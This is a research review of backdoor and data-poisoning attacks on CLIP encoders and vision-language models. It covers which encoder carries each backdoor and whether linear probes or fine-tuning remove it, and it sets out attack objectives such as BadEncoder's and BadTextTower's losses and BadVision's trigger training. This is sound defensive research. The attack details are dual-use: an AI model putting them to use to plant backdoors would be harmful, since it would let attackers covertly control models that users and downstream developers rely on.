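To find out which encoder carries a backdoor, Xiang and colleagues reproduced five published attacks on CLIP models that had a ViT-B/32 image encoder and started from OpenAI's weights. Their audit, DIFE, keeps each poisoned model frozen and varies only how it is used. For each use, they specify which output the system reads, where the trigger enters, what counts as success for the attacker, and which images or queries to test. Relative scores also need a clean result for comparison.

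BadEncoder, the Carlini and Terzis attack, and BadCLIP (Siyuan Liang and colleagues, 2024) all plant an image trigger that works with ordinary class sentences. The fourth attack, by Jiawang Bai and colleagues (2024), is also called BadCLIP. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes the fifth, which poisons captions.

The encoder swap located the backdoors from BadEncoder and Liang's BadCLIP in the image encoder, as it had for the Carlini and Terzis backdoor. The table shows how often triggered CIFAR-10 images received the target label. The temperature always came from the clean model. Mixing encoders presumably works because the models share a starting point, so their embedding spaces are still aligned.

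| Attack | Both encoders clean | Only image encoder poisoned | Only text encoder poisoned | Both poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 9.88% | 99.98% | 9.88% | 99.98% |
| BadCLIP (Liang) | 9.92% | 99.93% | 9.94% | 99.94% |
| Carlini and Terzis | 9.91% | 99.99% | 9.94% | 100.00% |

They summarised each row by the share of the full effect that the poisoned image encoder produces alone:

$$
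\frac{a_{\text{image}}-a_{\text{clean}}}{a_{\text{both}}-a_{\text{clean}}}
$$

Each $a$ is the success rate for one combination. For all three attacks, the ratio is at least 0.9999 for the image encoder and at most 0.0003 for the text encoder. This is expected for BadEncoder, which alters only the image encoder. Liang's BadCLIP uses the target's text to shape the trigger and trains with CLIP's two-encoder set-up, but its backdoor still ends up in the image encoder.

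Anyone who reuses only the image encoder therefore gets the whole backdoor. Classifiers trained on its frozen features also gave the target label to more than 99.9% of triggered images. Replacing the text encoder with a clean one does not remove the backdoor. The results for these attacks were stable where Xiang and colleagues repeated the poisoning with three random seeds, but the encoder swaps cover only one architecture and ten classes.

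Bai's BadCLIP behaves differently because the attacker trains a text prompt along with the image trigger, and the attack needs both. With both, every image received the target label, compared with 9.98% with the trigger alone and 10.02% with the prompt alone. A user who writes ordinary class sentences is therefore safe from this attack in zero-shot classification.

### Why is the audit's retrieval score almost zero?

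In the audit's image-text retrieval test, BadEncoder, Liang's BadCLIP and the Carlini and Terzis attack all score 0.01%. Despite these near-zero scores, the trigger should still affect at least some kinds of search, because search ranks results by the same image-text similarity that zero-shot classification uses.

The test's definition is unclear about where the trigger goes. The specification allows a trigger in the image or the text, and counts a success when the "target concept is promoted". Elsewhere, Xiang and colleagues describe the result as text-query retrieval. If the query is text, an image trigger can only matter when the searched collection contains triggered images, and they do not describe such a collection for this test. The score is one in 10,000, and CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so it could be a single hit or the rate expected from guessing.

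A follow-up test on COCO, a set of captioned everyday photographs, makes this clearer. Its trigger is the nonsense word "xbtd", which is added to the start of the text query and is unrelated to the image triggers. For the four attacks with image triggers, including Bai's, no ranking measure changed at all, in one case to four decimal places. Adding a nonsense word to 200 queries would normally shift at least a few rankings, so the queries were probably identical with and without the "attack". Under the audit's own rules, these results should be marked as not applicable.

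Singh and colleagues tested search in the opposite direction, using a triggered image to find matching captions in a 5,000-item COCO sample. They counted the attack as successful if the target, "banana", appeared in any of the top five captions.

| Trigger | ResNet-50, zero-shot | ResNet-50, caption search | ViT-B/32, zero-shot | ViT-B/32, caption search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 99.2% | 99.4% | 89.9% | 85.6% |
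| Striped patch | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| Blended noise | 99.4% | 99.3% | 50.9% | 59.9% |
| BadCLIP (Liang) | 98.8% | 99.8% | 95.0% | 96.8% |

The two uses give similar results because searching a list of captions with an image is essentially zero-shot classification with more sentences to choose from. Liang's BadCLIP appears in both studies with a ViT-B/32 encoder, scoring 96.8% here and 0.01% in the audit. Trigger placement is a much better explanation for this gap than the teams' separate poisoning of their models, which is unlikely to account for it alone.

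Neither study clearly shows whether the backdoor would work in a photo search engine. Suppose an attacker uploads a picture containing the trigger and a user searches for "banana". The poisoned encoder has embedded the picture, so the backdoor could push it up the results, but it would have to compete with real photographs of bananas. CLIP's loss gives some reason to expect the attack to succeed, since half of the loss trains the model to pick the right image for each caption, and in poisoned pairs that image contains the trigger. Zero-shot tests don't measure this because they rank sentences for one image and never compare images with each other.

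### Can the text encoder carry a backdoor?

Poisoned captions are the obvious way to attack the text encoder. Yao and colleagues generated such captions and reported high success with text triggers, but the attack was much weaker when Xiang and colleagues reproduced it. In the attack's own test on CC3M, only 7.5% of triggered queries brought the target into the top five results. Xiang and colleagues tried seven other settings, with up to three times as much poison and twice as many training passes, and the best reached 21.5%.

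Xiang and colleagues used triggered text to reorder a fixed list of candidates, and neither version promoted the target. The target came first 2.5 percentage points less often with the original settings and 5 points less often with the best ones. Swapping encoders revealed no effect in either one.

Xiang and colleagues conclude that poisoning captions does not by itself give an attacker control of the text encoder. That is a reasonable warning against assuming such control, but the evidence is thin. The attack reproduced poorly in its own test, so these results cannot show what a successful version would do elsewhere. In the reordering test with the original settings, the target already came first 98.5% of the time without the trigger, so the trigger could have added at most 1.5 percentage points. The COCO search avoids the problem of a fixed short list, but they ran this search only with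 the original settings. The trigger left the first-place rate unchanged and raised the top-five rate by half a percentage point.

To show that a text encoder can carry a backdoor, Xiang and colleagues built one themselves, called BadTextTower. They trained only the text encoder so that a sentence about a car, preceded by "xbtd", would behave like a sentence about an aeroplane. The main part of the loss is

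$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in X_{\text{plane}}}\mathrm{CE}\big(\tilde{s}(x,P^{\tau}),\text{car}\big)+\big[m+\cos(u^{\tau}_{\text{car}},u_{\text{car}})-\cos(u^{\tau}_{\text{car}},u_{\text{plane}})\big]_+
$$

In the first term, $P^{\tau}$ is the list of class sentences with the triggered car sentence in place of the normal one, and $\tilde{s}$ gives the model's similarity scores. The cross-entropy CE is low when photographs of aeroplanes match the triggered car sentence best. In the second term, $u^{\tau}_{\text{car}}$ is the embedding of the triggered car sentence, and $u_{\text{car}}$ and $u_{\text{plane}}$ are the embeddings of the normal car and aeroplane sentences. This term becomes zero once the triggered sentence is closer to the normal aeroplane sentence than to the normal car sentence by a margin $m$. Two other parts of the loss preserve the model's behaviour on normal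 sentences and keep pictures of other things from matching the triggered sentence.

The model matched 99.1% of aeroplane photographs to the car sentence containing the trigger, and its clean accuracy was 97.97%. The encoder swap gave the opposite result to the earlier one. The attack succeeded for 99.1% of photographs whenever the text encoder was poisoned and for 0.1% whenever it was clean.

The backdoor also worked on COCO. Xiang and colleagues ran 200 searches for cars in a collection of 5,000 images, 250 of which showed aircraft. Adding "xbtd" raised the share of searches with an aircraft in first place by 52.5 percentage points. In one search, the best-placed aircraft rose from rank 886 to rank 1. The researchers also used the model to choose a picture from each of 500 groups of six, all made by a clean image generator. A clean CLIP model with a normal query chose the attacker's target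 in 24.8% of the groups, and the poisoned model with the trigger chose it in all of them.

You cannot tell from a high success rate which encoder is responsible. When Xiang and colleagues trained the image encoder instead, as a control, the triggered car sentence again won for 99.1% of aeroplane photographs. But in the reordering test, the trigger raised the target's first-place rate by only 21.5 points, compared with 96.5 points for the poisoned text encoder.

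BadTextTower requires a stronger attacker than ordinary data poisoning does. The attacker must distribute altered weights and then get a nonsense word into someone's query. This seems most plausible where software assembles queries from text that outsiders can write, such as product descriptions.

### What happens inside a large vision-language model?

Large vision-language models give free-text answers to questions about images. A typical one has an image encoder, a language model, and an adapter that converts the encoder's output into input for the language model. LLaVA, a widely used open model, uses CLIP's image encoder and keeps it frozen during training.

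A CLIP backdoor does not automatically carry over to such a model. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, point out that these models read the encoder's hidden states, which can contain more than 40,000 numbers, instead of the final embedding, which has perhaps 512. CLIP's loss acts on the final embedding, so poisoning may leave much of the hidden states' normal content intact.

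Liu and Zhang tested whether data poisoning could make triggered images resemble one particular target image. With a ViT-B/32 encoder and COCO photographs, the average cosine similarity to the target was 0.232 in a clean model, 0.265 after the Carlini and Terzis attack and 0.244 after Liang's BadCLIP. Both attacks were designed to match triggered images to a class name in text, not to a chosen image, and Liu and Zhang concluded that they do not suit this purpose. They did not connect the poisoned encoders to a language model, so the experiment does not show whether LLaVA would describe a triggered image of a dog as a banana.

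Attacks that train the encoder directly can change the language model's final answer. Liu and Zhang's attack, BadVision, first freezes the encoder and searches for a nearly invisible pattern that moves every image towards the target. The pattern changes no pixel value by more than 8 out of 255. BadVision then trains the encoder to complete that move, to leave clean images where they were, and to ignore other disturbances of the same kind. The training used 5,000 images and required no knowledge of the language model.

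An attack succeeded if the model's caption for a triggered image named the main content of the target, such as a cat on a carpet. On five sets of photographs, BadVision succeeded 100% of the time in LLaVA-1.5. It succeeded 98% to 99% of the time in MiniGPT-4, whose image encoder comes from another family, EVA. The backdoor also worked in a larger version of LLaVA without further training. Part of the effect comes from the pattern itself, since a similar pattern without any backdoor succeeded on 10% to 53% of images in LLaVA.

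In the same comparison, BadEncoder succeeded at least 99% of the time in MiniGPT-4 but only about 2% of the time in LLaVA, where performance on clean images also collapsed. Liu and Zhang suggest that LLaVA's smaller CLIP encoder could not both learn the backdoor and keep its normal abilities. The low rate in LLaVA therefore reflects a damaged encoder, and the adapter and language model may not have blocked the backdoor.

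A vision-language model can have a backdoor even when its image encoder is clean, in which case replacing the encoder would not remove the backdoor. In the main experiments of *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the attacker poisons the data used to train the adapter, while the encoder and language model stay frozen. The triggers include a patch, a Blended overlay and a WaNet warp, and the target output is the phrase "you have been hacked lol".

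Yang and colleagues let the attacker change only the adapter because the official encoder weights are public, so anyone can compare a suspicious copy with them. This check would catch BadVision or a poisoned checkpoint. But it requires access to the weights, which *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* assumes defenders of frozen encoders lack. It would also miss a backdoor that the official model learned from poisoned web data, because the copy would match the original.

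## Does the backdoor survive a linear probe?

In a comparison of thirteen attacks, ordinary patches and overlays produced the target label almost every time in zero-shot use, but failed when the same encoders were tested with a linear probe on ImageNet. Two attacks with specially designed triggers still worked with the probe. On CIFAR-10, however, even a simple patch succeeded almost every time. The most likely explanation is the position of the triggered images in the encoder's embedding space, since a probe assigns them a target label such as "banana" only if they lie on the same side of its boundary as real photographs of bananas.

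A zero-shot classifier takes its class vectors from sentences, while a linear probe learns its own from labelled photographs. The probe therefore doesn't use any captions, including the banana captions that the poisoned pairs link to the trigger.

### The first sign of a difference

Carlini and Terzis noticed in 2021 that a backdoor could work against the zero-shot classifier but not against the linear probe. They trained their probes on the embeddings of 50,000 random ImageNet photographs, about 50 per class. With targeted poisoning, by contrast, the probe was vulnerable exactly when the zero-shot classifier was. They left the reason for this difference to future work.

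With targeted poisoning, the probe was trained on clean images, so it can only have misclassified the chosen image if the poisoning moved that image's embedding along directions that also separate ordinary photographs. A trigger is a visual feature that clean images lack, so the encoder can instead represent it along a direction that hardly matters for them.

### Thirteen attacks under an ImageNet probe

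Liang and colleagues published much more detailed figures in 2026. They started from OpenAI's ResNet-50 model and trained it for ten passes over 500,000 CC3M pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, at a learning rate of 0.000001. The BadNet patch measured 16 by 16 pixels, about 0.5% of the image, and the Blended noise had a strength of 0.2. They then trained a linear probe on each encoder.

| Attack | Zero-shot ASR | ASR under ImageNet probe | Probe's clean accuracy |
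|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 97.00% | 0.19% | 64.50% |
| Blended | 99.62% | 0.01% | 64.32% |
| WaNet | 98.37% | 0.00% | 64.48% |
| BadCLIP (Liang) | 98.81% | 76.00% | 64.61% |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 87.43% | 64.44% |

A probe on the clean encoder reached 65.21% accuracy, so the low success rates do not come from broken classifiers. In the usual test with 49,950 triggered images, BadNet's 0.19% is about 95 images and Blended's 0.01% is about five. A classifier with 64% accuracy makes roughly 18,000 mistakes on that many clean images. If those mistakes fell evenly across the wrong classes, about 18 images would be labeled "banana". The Blended result therefore shows no sign of the backdoor, and the BadNet result shows a faint one at most.

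The other eight attacks scored below 1.4% under the probe. Two had already failed in zero-shot use, but four had succeeded on more than 88% of images. High zero-shot success is therefore a poor predictor of success under an ImageNet probe.

The same pattern appeared with CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder, where BadNet scored 0.05%, Blended 0.04%, BadCLIP 89.26% and BadCLIP++ 98.74%. It did not hold for ALBEF, FLAVA and UniCL, three image-text models with other designs, where BadNet scored between 31% and 51% and Blended between 38% and 57%. These models differ from CLIP in too many ways to identify the cause, but linear probing evidently does not always stop attacks that use simple triggers.

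BadCLIP and BadCLIP++ differ from the simple attacks mainly in their triggers, which the attacker optimises in advance on a clean CLIP model. BadCLIP++ normally also adds its own loss terms during poisoning. Liang and colleagues removed these terms for the tests on other models, so the backdoor can apparently survive the probe without a special training loss.

However, some of this success may not come from a backdoor. An optimised patch can cause an image to be classified as a banana even with a clean encoder, and the comparison includes no success rate for the same patches on a clean encoder. It is therefore unclear how much of the 76.00% and 87.43% is due to the poisoning and how much to the patch alone.

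### How can a probe ignore the trigger?

An invented example shows how a zero-shot classifier and a probe can classify the same embedding differently. Suppose embeddings have three coordinates, standing for banana, dog and trigger. Clean banana photographs lie at (1, 0, 0), while clean dog photographs and the dog sentence lie at (0, 1, 0). Poisoning has moved the banana sentence to (0.6, 0, 0.8) and a dog photograph with the trigger to about (0.1, 0.59, 0.8).

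The zero-shot scores for the triggered dog are

$$
\text{banana: } 0.1\times0.6+0.8\times0.8=0.70,\qquad \text{dog: } 0.59
$$

so "banana" wins. Clean photographs still get the right labels. A clean banana scores 0.6 for "banana" and 0 for "dog", and a clean dog scores 0 and 1.

Now train a probe on the clean photographs, starting with all weights at zero. With the usual classification loss, the gradient for the weights $w_c$ of class $c$ is

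$$
\nabla_{w_c}\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_{ic}-y_{ic})\,v_i
$$

where $v_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th training image, $p_{ic}$ is the probability the probe gives class $c$, and $y_{ic}$ is 1 if $c$ is the true class and 0 otherwise. Every update is a weighted sum of clean embeddings. None of them has a trigger component, so the probe's weight on the trigger axis stays at zero.

The simplest such probe has the weights (1, 0, 0) for banana and (0, 1, 0) for dog. It scores the triggered dog image 0.1 for "banana" and 0.59 for "dog", so the trigger fails. A fully trained probe would have different weights, but in this symmetrical example it would predict the same class.

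The table adds a second attack, which moves the triggered dog all the way onto the clean banana photographs.

| Position of the triggered dog | Zero-shot: banana / dog | Probe: banana / dog |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.59, 0.8) | **0.70** / 0.59 | 0.10 / **0.59** |
| (1, 0, 0) | **0.60** / 0 | **1** / 0 |

The second attack fools both classifiers, and no change to the probe's training could prevent this without also misclassifying real bananas.

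Real embeddings have many more dimensions (1,024 for OpenAI's ResNet-50), and a large set of photographs will vary at least slightly along nearly all directions. The probe can then put some weight on the trigger direction by accident. In the example, that weight would have to be large for the backdoor to work. If the banana weights were (1, 0, $t$), "banana" would win only once $0.1+0.8t$ exceeded 0.59, which requires $t$ above about 0.61.

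How the probe is trained can also matter. If its weights start at random values, a direction absent from the clean images keeps its random weight unless a penalty on large weights shrinks it. A probe trained for a long time with little penalty can put large weights on directions in which clean images barely differ. Liang and colleagues do not report these settings for their probes, so it is unclear how much they contributed to the near-zero rates.

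The example works because two image embeddings can match the same sentence without being close to each other. If both have a cosine similarity of $c$ with the sentence, the similarity between them can be as low as $2c^2-1$. For $c=0.7$, that is $-0.02$, an angle of slightly more than 90°. CLIP's image and text embeddings also tend to occupy separate regions of the shared space (the modality gap), so even correct pairs have modest similarities. Triggered images can therefore match the banana sentence while their embeddings are far from those of real banana images.

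Measurements from poisoned encoders fit this account. In Bansal and colleagues' model, triggered images had a similarity of only 0.25 to real bananas. In Liang and colleagues' two-dimensional projection of embeddings, BadCLIP++'s triggered images lay closer to real bananas than BadCLIP's did. BadCLIP++ also did better under the linear probe.

Their CIFAR-100 probe supports the same conclusion. This dataset of small photographs has a hundred classes, none of them bananas, so they counted predictions in a related group, presumably fruit and vegetables. The probe put 86.63% of triggered images in that group for BadCLIP++ and 47.67% for BadCLIP, but 2.21% for Blended and 0.72% for BadNet. If the group is fruit, the two designed triggers, unlike the simple ones, move images towards pictures of fruit.

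This evidence is indirect. A direct test would measure, in a single poisoned encoder, how far each triggered image lies from clean banana images and whether the probe labels it "banana". It would also help to remove the component along the trigger direction and see which of the two classifiers changes its prediction.

### Moving triggered images onto real ones

*BadEncoder* is a deliberate version of the second attack in the example. The attacker chooses a downstream task and a target class, then collects at least one "reference" image of that class, for instance online. The attacker also needs a set of unlabelled images, which can differ from the encoder's original training data. The attacker never sees the downstream classifier's training data or interferes with its training.

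With a single trigger and a single reference image, the attacker looks for an altered encoder $f'$ that minimises

$$
-\,\mathbb{E}_x\,s\big(f'(x\oplus e),f'(r)\big)-\lambda_1\,s\big(f'(r),f(r)\big)-\lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_x\,s\big(f'(x),f(x)\big)
$$

where $f$ is the clean encoder, $x$ an unlabelled image, $e$ the trigger, $r$ the reference image and $s$ a measure of similarity. The numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the importance of the last two terms.

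The first term pulls triggered images towards the reference image. Alone, it would also let the encoder move the reference image towards the triggered ones, perhaps far from other pictures of its class. The second term prevents this by keeping the reference image near its original position. The third keeps other clean images where they were, so that a classifier built on the encoder stays accurate.

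CLIP's own loss has nothing like the first term, since it compares images with captions and never directly rewards a triggered image for resembling a photograph of the target. This may be the most important difference between BadEncoder and ordinary data poisoning, and it explains why a probe offers little protection against BadEncoder.

*BadEncoder* reports that its attack succeeded on 99% of triggered images in a test with an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and a classifier for German traffic signs. It also reports high success rates on OpenAI's CLIP encoder. In most of the tests with the researchers' own encoders, the classifiers lost no more than one percentage point of accuracy. Neural Cleanse and MNTD, two detection methods that inspect a finished classifier, failed to recognise the backdoored ones.

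Xiang and colleagues later reproduced the attack on a CLIP ViT-B/32 model. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained on the model's frozen image features gave the target label to 99.96% of triggered images.

The comparison of thirteen attacks lists BadEncoder at 1.38% under the ImageNet probe, which seems to contradict this but is weak evidence about the original attack. Liang and colleagues describe their version as patches of random noise paired with the caption "A photo of banana", which is much closer to BadNet than to the objective above.

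### Why does a simple patch survive on CIFAR-10?

Xiang and colleagues also reproduced the Carlini and Terzis attack, which uses ordinary data poisoning and has no term that pulls triggered images towards real ones. On CIFAR-10 with a frozen-feature classifier, it succeeded on 100.00% of triggered images, and the average over three repetitions was 99.98%. These results are hard to reconcile with the 0.19% for BadNet on ImageNet.

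| | Carlini and Terzis | Liang and colleagues | Xiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/32 |
| Poisoning | From scratch | Of a finished model | Of a finished model |
| Classifier's data | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | CIFAR-10, 10 classes |
| Target | An ImageNet class | Banana | Aeroplane |
| Simple patch with frozen features | Can fail when zero-shot succeeds | 0.19% and 0.05% | 100.00% |

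The type of encoder cannot explain the difference, since BadNet also failed under the probe with a ViT-B/32. The attacker's capabilities don't explain it either, because in both later studies the attacker took a pretrained CLIP model and trained it further on poisoned data.

Having fewer classes makes the attack easier. On ImageNet, "banana" has to score higher than 999 other classes, including other fruits, while on CIFAR-10 the other nine classes besides "aeroplane" are mostly animals. But luck alone would not produce these results. If the triggered images clustered in a random class each time, that class would be the target in all three repetitions only about once in a thousand tries.

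The training data may be a better explanation. The reproduced models label about 98% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, which suggests that the researchers planted the backdoor using CIFAR-10 images captioned with class sentences. Training would then pull thousands of real aeroplanes and all the triggered images towards the same few sentences. If both groups reached a similarity of 0.95 with the same sentence, the formula above would put the similarity between the groups at 0.80 or more, and a probe could hardly separate them. In CC3M, pictures of bananas are rare and their captions vary, so nothing forces them and the triggered images together.

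The size of the trigger may also contribute. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so a 16-by-16 patch covers a quarter of the image if it is added before the image is enlarged.

Separating these explanations would require training an ImageNet probe and a CIFAR-10 probe on the same poisoned encoder, with a target class that both datasets share. The comparison of thirteen attacks comes close because it includes a CIFAR-10 probe, on which BadNet scored 23.39%, WaNet 30.81%, BadCLIP 8.06% and BadCLIP++ 47.80%. But CIFAR-10 has no banana class, and the target for this column seems to be "dog". If the encoders were the ones poisoned to produce "banana", as the identical zero-shot figures suggest, these percentages measure how often the probe happened to label triggered images "dog", not how often the attack succeeded.

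Xiang and colleagues report one case in which the probe appears more vulnerable than the zero-shot classifier. Bai's BadCLIP scored 9.73% with ordinary class sentences and 100.00% with frozen features. But this attack fails without its specially trained prompt, and a classifier on frozen image features has no text prompt. The study also lists 100.00% for the attack's own test, which includes the prompt. The probe figure may therefore come from that test, so it is weak evidence that the probe is more vulnerable.

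### What if the target is not one of the classes?

A trigger can disrupt a classifier that has no "banana" label, so checking only for "banana" predictions would miss the damage. In the house-number tests by Liang and colleagues, the probe on the BadNet encoder classified only 13% of triggered images correctly, little better than guessing among ten digits.

| Attack | Zero-shot ASR on ImageNet | SVHN errors, clean images | SVHN errors, triggered images | Triggered images given the commonest wrong digit |
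|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 97.00% | 40.85% | 86.92% | 61.55% |
| Blended | 99.62% | 41.71% | 80.59% | 73.91% |
| WaNet | 98.37% | 39.80% | 61.09% | 37.12% |
| BadCLIP (Liang) | 98.81% | 40.23% | 78.55% | 39.88% |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 41.03% | 84.76% | 76.85% |
| VLTrojan | 2.69% | 42.15% | 82.08% | 72.21% |

For BadNet and Blended, most of these errors went to a single digit. A tight cluster of triggered images would produce this pattern, because a probe trained without triggered images still has to assign the cluster to some class. The pattern also suggests a limit to the three-coordinate example, in which the triggered dog keeps enough of its original content for the probe to classify it correctly. In Bansal and colleagues' model, a triggered image hardly resembled its original, so a probe may well give it a wrong label unrelated to bananas.

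The same could be happening on ImageNet. An ASR of 0.19% means that the probe rarely predicted "banana", but it doesn't measure how often the probe was still correct. The comparison includes no overall error rate for triggered ImageNet images.

Whether the backdoor causes the SVHN errors is less clear. VLTrojan, an attack designed for a different kind of vision-language model, almost never produced "banana" in zero-shot use, yet it disrupted the SVHN probe about as much as BadNet did. Its poisoning may have made the encoder cluster triggered images away from the text embedding for "banana", or the trigger may make digits hard to read. Adding each trigger to the same images and running them through a clean encoder would distinguish the two explanations, but the comparison gives no results for this test.

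The errors matter to the owner of the house-number reader whatever their cause. An attacker cannot easily choose in advance which wrong digit the system will give, because that depends on a classifier that someone else trains later. But anyone who can submit a few triggered pictures to the finished system can find out which digit it tends to give.

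## Does supervised fine-tuning of the encoder remove it?

In the one direct test on poisoned CLIP models, supervised fine-tuning cut the attack success rate (ASR) to zero or nearly zero for four standard triggers. A comparison with a linear probe suggests that changes in the encoder caused most of this drop. But the models were weak, the learning rate was high, and nobody checked whether the fine-tuned encoder still matches triggered images with the banana sentence.

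### The 2023 experiment

Bansal and colleagues started with ResNet-50 models that had each been trained from scratch on CC3M with 1,500 poisoned pairs. They then fine-tuned the image encoder on 50,000 clean, labelled ImageNet photographs, 50 per class. They trained for ten passes in batches of 64, with a learning rate that rose to 0.0001 over the first 500 updates and then declined.

| Trigger | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before (zero-shot) | Clean accuracy after |
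|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.94% | 0% | 19.06% | 40.86% |
| Blended | 99.45% | 0% | 18.33% | 41.34% |
| WaNet | 99.17% | 0% | 18.83% | 40.43% |
| Label-consistent | 83.58% | 0.17% | 19.33% | 41.42% |

The amount of poison made little difference. For BadNet, the ASR after fine-tuning was 0.15% with 75 poisoned pairs, 0.13% with 300 and 0% with 1,500. With 1,500 poisoned pairs in smaller datasets, it was 0.03% for a dataset of 500,000 pairs and 0.24% for one of 1.5 million. The highest ASR, 0.24%, is about 120 triggered images, compared with about 30 if ordinary mistakes were spread evenly across the classes. The small remainders could be traces of the backdoor or ordinary mistakes.

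Fine-tuning on much less clean data, 5,000 photographs (five per class), also gave an ASR of 0 for all four triggers. But the BadNet model then classified only 12.43% of clean images correctly, fewer than before fine-tuning, so few users would keep it. With 10,000 photographs, its clean accuracy was 21.88%.

### Did the encoder change, or only the classifier?

Supervised fine-tuning changes the encoder and replaces the classifier, and either change could lower the attack success rate (ASR). With OpenAI's ResNet-50, poisoned after pretraining, training a new classifier on the frozen encoder alone lowered BadNet's ASR to 0.19%. An ASR of 0 after fine-tuning that encoder would therefore be almost no evidence that fine-tuning had removed the backdoor from it.

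For the models in the 2023 experiment, an appendix provides a partial control. Bansal and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the frozen, BadNet-poisoned encoder, and its ASR was 89.81%. Together with the main results, this fills three of four cells:

| Image encoder | Classifier built from sentences | Classifier trained on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 99.94% | 89.81% |
| Poisoned, then fine-tuned | Not measured | 0% |

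Replacing the classifier lowered the attack's success rate by only about ten percentage points, and the rest of the drop came when the encoder was fine-tuned too. The comparison is reasonably fair because the probe's clean accuracy, about 40%, was close to the fine-tuned model's. Bansal and colleagues don't say how many photographs they used for the probe. They report similar behaviour for other attacks but give no figures.

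The 89.81% is far higher than the 0.19% for the same kind of trigger under another ImageNet probe. The most obvious difference is that one model trained on poisoned data throughout its pretraining, while the other had already trained on 400 million pairs before the attack.

The embeddings also suggest that the encoder changed. For the Blended trigger, the average distance between a photograph and its triggered copy fell from 1.62 to 0.71, equivalent to the angle between them falling from about 79 degrees to about 50. In a t-SNE plot, the triggered images no longer formed a separate cluster.

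The trigger still moved images further than in a clean model, where the distance was 0.4. This may be a remnant of the backdoor. But the clean model had not had supervised fine-tuning, and training an encoder to separate 1,000 classes could make it more sensitive to any kind of noise. Testing this would require fine-tuning a clean model in the same way and measuring the distance again.

### The missing control

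The empty cell in the table calls for a simple experiment. The tester takes the fine-tuned image encoder, puts it back together with the original text encoder, and runs the usual zero-shot test on clean and triggered images. Three results are possible:

- If clean accuracy holds up and the ASR is near zero, the encoder has lost the link between the trigger and the banana sentence.
- If clean accuracy holds up and the ASR is high, the link is still there and only the new classifier ignores it. Anyone who later used the encoder with sentences would be exposed again.
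- If clean accuracy collapses, the test is inconclusive, because the image embeddings no longer match any of the sentences properly.

The third result is a real risk at a learning rate of 0.0001, since nothing in the classification loss keeps the two encoders aligned. The tester could reduce the risk by saving the encoder at several points during fine-tuning and testing each copy. The tester could also keep the sentence-based class vectors fixed and train only the image encoder to fit them. The model then remains a zero-shot classifier throughout, and any fall in ASR must come from the image encoder.

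Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) used almost this set-up in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*. They froze the text encoder of a CLIP ViT-B/32 and trained the image encoder on labelled photographs. ImageNet accuracy was 59.58% before this training, which suggests that the class vectors came from the text encoder. However, they used the training to plant backdoors, with triggers on 3% of the images, and did not test whether an existing backdoor would survive training on clean labelled images.

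### Why would clean training erase a trigger it never shows?

Bansal and colleagues suggest that the cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. None of the clean photographs contains the trigger, so no example directly teaches the encoder to ignore it. But the weights that respond to the trigger also process ordinary photographs, so each update on those photographs may disturb the response.

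An inequality that Liang and colleagues derived for BadCLIP++ shows how the learning rate comes in. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when the attack works. After one step of gradient descent on clean data, it changes by

$$
\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}\le-\eta\,\langle g_{\text{bd}},g_{\text{ft}}\rangle+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa\,\eta^2\,\lVert g_{\text{ft}}\rVert^2
$$

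where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g_{\text{bd}}$ and $g_{\text{ft}}$ are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss, and $\kappa$ is a bound on how sharply the backdoor loss curves.

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the first term is negative, and a small enough step cannot weaken the backdoor. If they are at right angles, the first term is zero and the second limits how much a step can weaken the backdoor. That limit grows with the square of the learning rate, so a tenfold increase in $\eta$ allows a hundred times as much damage per step.

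Liang and colleagues applied this to CLIP's own loss and to an attack designed to keep the gradients aligned. An ordinary patch is not designed to do that. The 2023 experiment also used AdamW, which rescales its steps, so the inequality is only a rough guide there.

Abdelraheem and colleagues found some evidence that a backdoor and a model's ordinary abilities can be nearly independent. They estimated the weight change responsible for the backdoor and subtracted it from the poisoned model. On ImageNet, this lowered BadNet's attack success rate from 93.56% to 1.96%, while clean accuracy fell only from 67.23% to 63.85%. If the two are this easy to separate, clean training may do little to directly preserve or remove the backdoor, and its survival may depend mostly on how far the weights drift.

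Yet the 5,000-image run removed the backdoor with very little training. If Bansal and colleagues kept their other settings, the run had about 790 updates, and the learning rate was still rising for the first 500. The sum of the learning rate over all updates is about half that of their contrastive fine-tuning, which left BadNet at 99.8%. By this measure, the supervised run should have moved the weights less.

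The sum of the squared learning rates, however, is about five times as large for the supervised run, so the high learning rate could still be the reason. The classification loss or the new classifier could also be the reason. The classifier's low accuracy after 5,000 images suggests that it started from random weights, in which case its early mistakes would have pushed the encoder in fairly arbitrary directions. Bansal and colleagues report only one learning rate for supervised fine-tuning, so their results can't separate these causes.

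### Would it work on a stronger encoder?

People who fine-tune a good CLIP model usually want to preserve what it already knows. Abdelraheem and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00001, a tenth of the rate in the 2023 experiment, and made ten passes over 45,000 ImageNet photographs. Their ViT-B/32 ended with a clean accuracy of about 67%. Such gentle training may leave more of a backdoor in place than training that raises a weak model's accuracy from 19% to 41%.

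A brief search of arXiv found no direct test of this for either OpenAI's ResNet-50 or the vision transformers, at any learning rate. Such a test would take a strong CLIP model poisoned with image-caption pairs and fine-tune its image encoder on clean labelled images.

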